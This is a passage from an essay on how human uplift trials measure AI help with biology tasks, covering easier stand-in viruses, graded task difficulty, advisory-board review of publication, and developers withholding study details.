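A safe stand-in may be easier than the real task. Active Site acknowledges that its virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. An easier task inflates the success rates of both groups, but it could raise or lower the measured uplift, because AI might be most useful for the complications that the stand-in leaves out, or useless for them. Researchers could use several harmless tasks of increasing difficulty and see whether the benefit from AI grows or shrinks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.2 on the easiest task, 1.5 on the next and 2 on the hardest,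 a small gain on an easy stand-in would not show that the gain on the real task was small. Any estimate for a task harder than those tested would still be a guess.

Publication also carries some risk, since a detailed account of where novices fail could help someone avoid the same failures. Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security assessed the risks and authorized the paper. The board included a representative from each of two funders of the trial, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. There is no sign that either funder misused its position, but a board that can stop publication for safety reasons could also stop it because a result is embarrassing. A safer arrangement would let the board remove dangerous details but guarantee that the main results appear.

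Some AI developers withhold much more than safety requires. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Readers need these details to interpret the results, and publishing them would not help an attacker.
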